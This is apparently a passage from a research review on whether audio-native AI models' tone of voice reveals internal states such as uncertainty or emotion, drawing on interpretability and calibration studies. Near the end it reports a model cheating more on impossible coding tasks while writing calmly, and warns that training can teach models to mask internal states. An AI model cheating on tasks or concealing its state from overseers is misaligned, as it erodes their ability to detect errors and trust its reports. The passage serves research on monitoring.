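No published study seems to have performed this swap in an audio-native model and measured the tone. The closest experiment, in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used the text-to-speech model IndexTTS2. The model read the same text in the same voice, once with a neutral style reference and once with an emotional one. The researchers then copied the outputs of 23 to 27 internal components, about 5 percent of those they considered, from the emotional reading into the neutral one.

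The swap raised pitch by 3.57 semitones for happiness and 2.77 for anger, and lowered it by 1.01 for sadness. Pitch moved in the expected direction in all 24 pairs for happiness and anger and in 23 of 24 for sadness. This is good evidence that internal activity can change the delivery when the words are fixed. But a style reference had specified the emotion, so although the experiment shows how a requested emotion reaches the voice, it doesn't show that an unrequested state also does.

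Du and colleagues also found that a large change inside the network may have only a small effect on the voice. They pushed the final hidden states along an averaged emotion direction until the internal emotion score moved at least as far as it had in the swap, but the pitch changed only 17 to 27 percent as much as it had in the swap. A probe could therefore find a clear sign of doubt in a model's hidden states even when that doubt barely affects how the model sounds.

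The Duopra study tested a conversational model with the text fixed, but it measured intelligibility. Chen and colleagues trained the model's backbone to use software tools, which shifted the hidden states, and the speech became harder to understand. They then froze the backbone and retrained only the projector, so that the speech head received something closer to its original input. The table shows the errors on 221 utterances with the same text, speaker and synthesis settings.

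| Projector | Chinese characters wrong | English words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.01% | 9.74% |
| Retrained | 2.58% | 7.66% |

The team used the test utterances to choose among four versions of the projector, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Still, the hidden-state route clearly affects the sound in this model.

The result is also a reason to interpret a successful swap cautiously. Retraining had garbled the speech by changing the hidden states, but the garbling had nothing to do with doubt. In the Sydney example, a swap could likewise remove the pause even if the pause came from a feature of the hidden states unrelated to confidence. To establish that the voice reflects confidence, the researcher would also have to show, across many questions, that the model hesitates more when it is less confident.

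*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) applies the same logic to systems that turn brain recordings into speech. People spoke, mimed and imagined the same sentences. The researchers then swapped the decoder's internal activity between these conditions and measured the effect on the decoded speech. The design is therefore practical, and there is no obvious obstacle to trying it on an open audio-native model.

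### Vocal confidence and correctness

There also seems to be no published study of whether audio-native models sound less sure when they are wrong. Anyone with access to a voice assistant could start by asking it thousands of questions in one neutral voice, collecting answers that have the same words but are right for some questions and wrong for others, and comparing their pauses and pitch. The test for an unlicensed signal described earlier would then show whether adding the delivery predicts errors better than the transcript and conversation alone.

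Open models allow a sharper test. If the voice reflects an internal state, hesitation should track the model's internal confidence more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer should sound steady when the hidden states indicate high confidence, and a right answer that was a lucky guess should sound hesitant. A researcher could estimate internal confidence with a probe like Cacioli's and check whether pauses track that estimate or correctness more closely.

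Delays before an answer must be interpreted carefully because they may have mechanical causes. Duopra took an average of 14.9 seconds to deliver a factual answer when it had to pass requests to another model, but 10.4 seconds when it could also use the tools directly. The 4.5-second difference mostly reflects how the software handles requests, though a similar delay in a person might suggest doubt.

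Even if a model hesitates more often when it is wrong, its hesitation might not help a user much in judging a single answer, because most answers are right. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, and the model hesitates in 30 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones, about 86 percent of hesitant answers would still be correct.

### Removing the sign and leaving the state

If a model did sound hesitant when it was uncertain, a developer might treat the hesitation as a fault. Rewarding a steady tone could remove it without making the model more accurate or changing its internal confidence. Duopra's backbone was frozen during the repair, so the same hidden states produced different speech. A developer could easily retrain a projector in the same way to remove hesitation, leaving every sign of uncertainty in the backbone.

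Cacioli's experiment shows that training can make stated confidence less informative too. In the first attempt to improve it, nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the model's stated confidence became even worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its score fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added low-confidence examples, the score rose to 0.774, although the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. A developer could therefore try to put the uncertainty into the words, where users can understand it, instead of training it out of the voice.

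Hiding a state matters more when the state affects what the model does. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that strengthening a pattern associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a text model, made it cheat more on impossible coding tasks, though in some cases its writing remained calm and methodical. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to mask them. The same could happen with a model's voice, though no one seems to have tested this.

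Such a pattern represents an emotion and can influence behaviour, but neither the pattern nor a matching tone of voice establishes that the model feels anything. The emotion represented may be someone else's. Anthropic found that the desperation pattern also became active when Claude read desperate emails from other people. If an audio-native model has similar patterns, a sad voice in a condolence could reflect a representation of the user's grief. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that Claude's patterns change its output but don't reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things.

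A developer who wants to use the voice as a warning sign should measure how well it predicts errors before and after any training that changes the model's tone. If the voice predicts errors less well after training, but a probe on the hidden states works as well as before, the training has probably masked the model's uncertainty rather than reduced it. The developer can still monitor the hidden states, but outside researchers who can only hear the model will have lost the signal.
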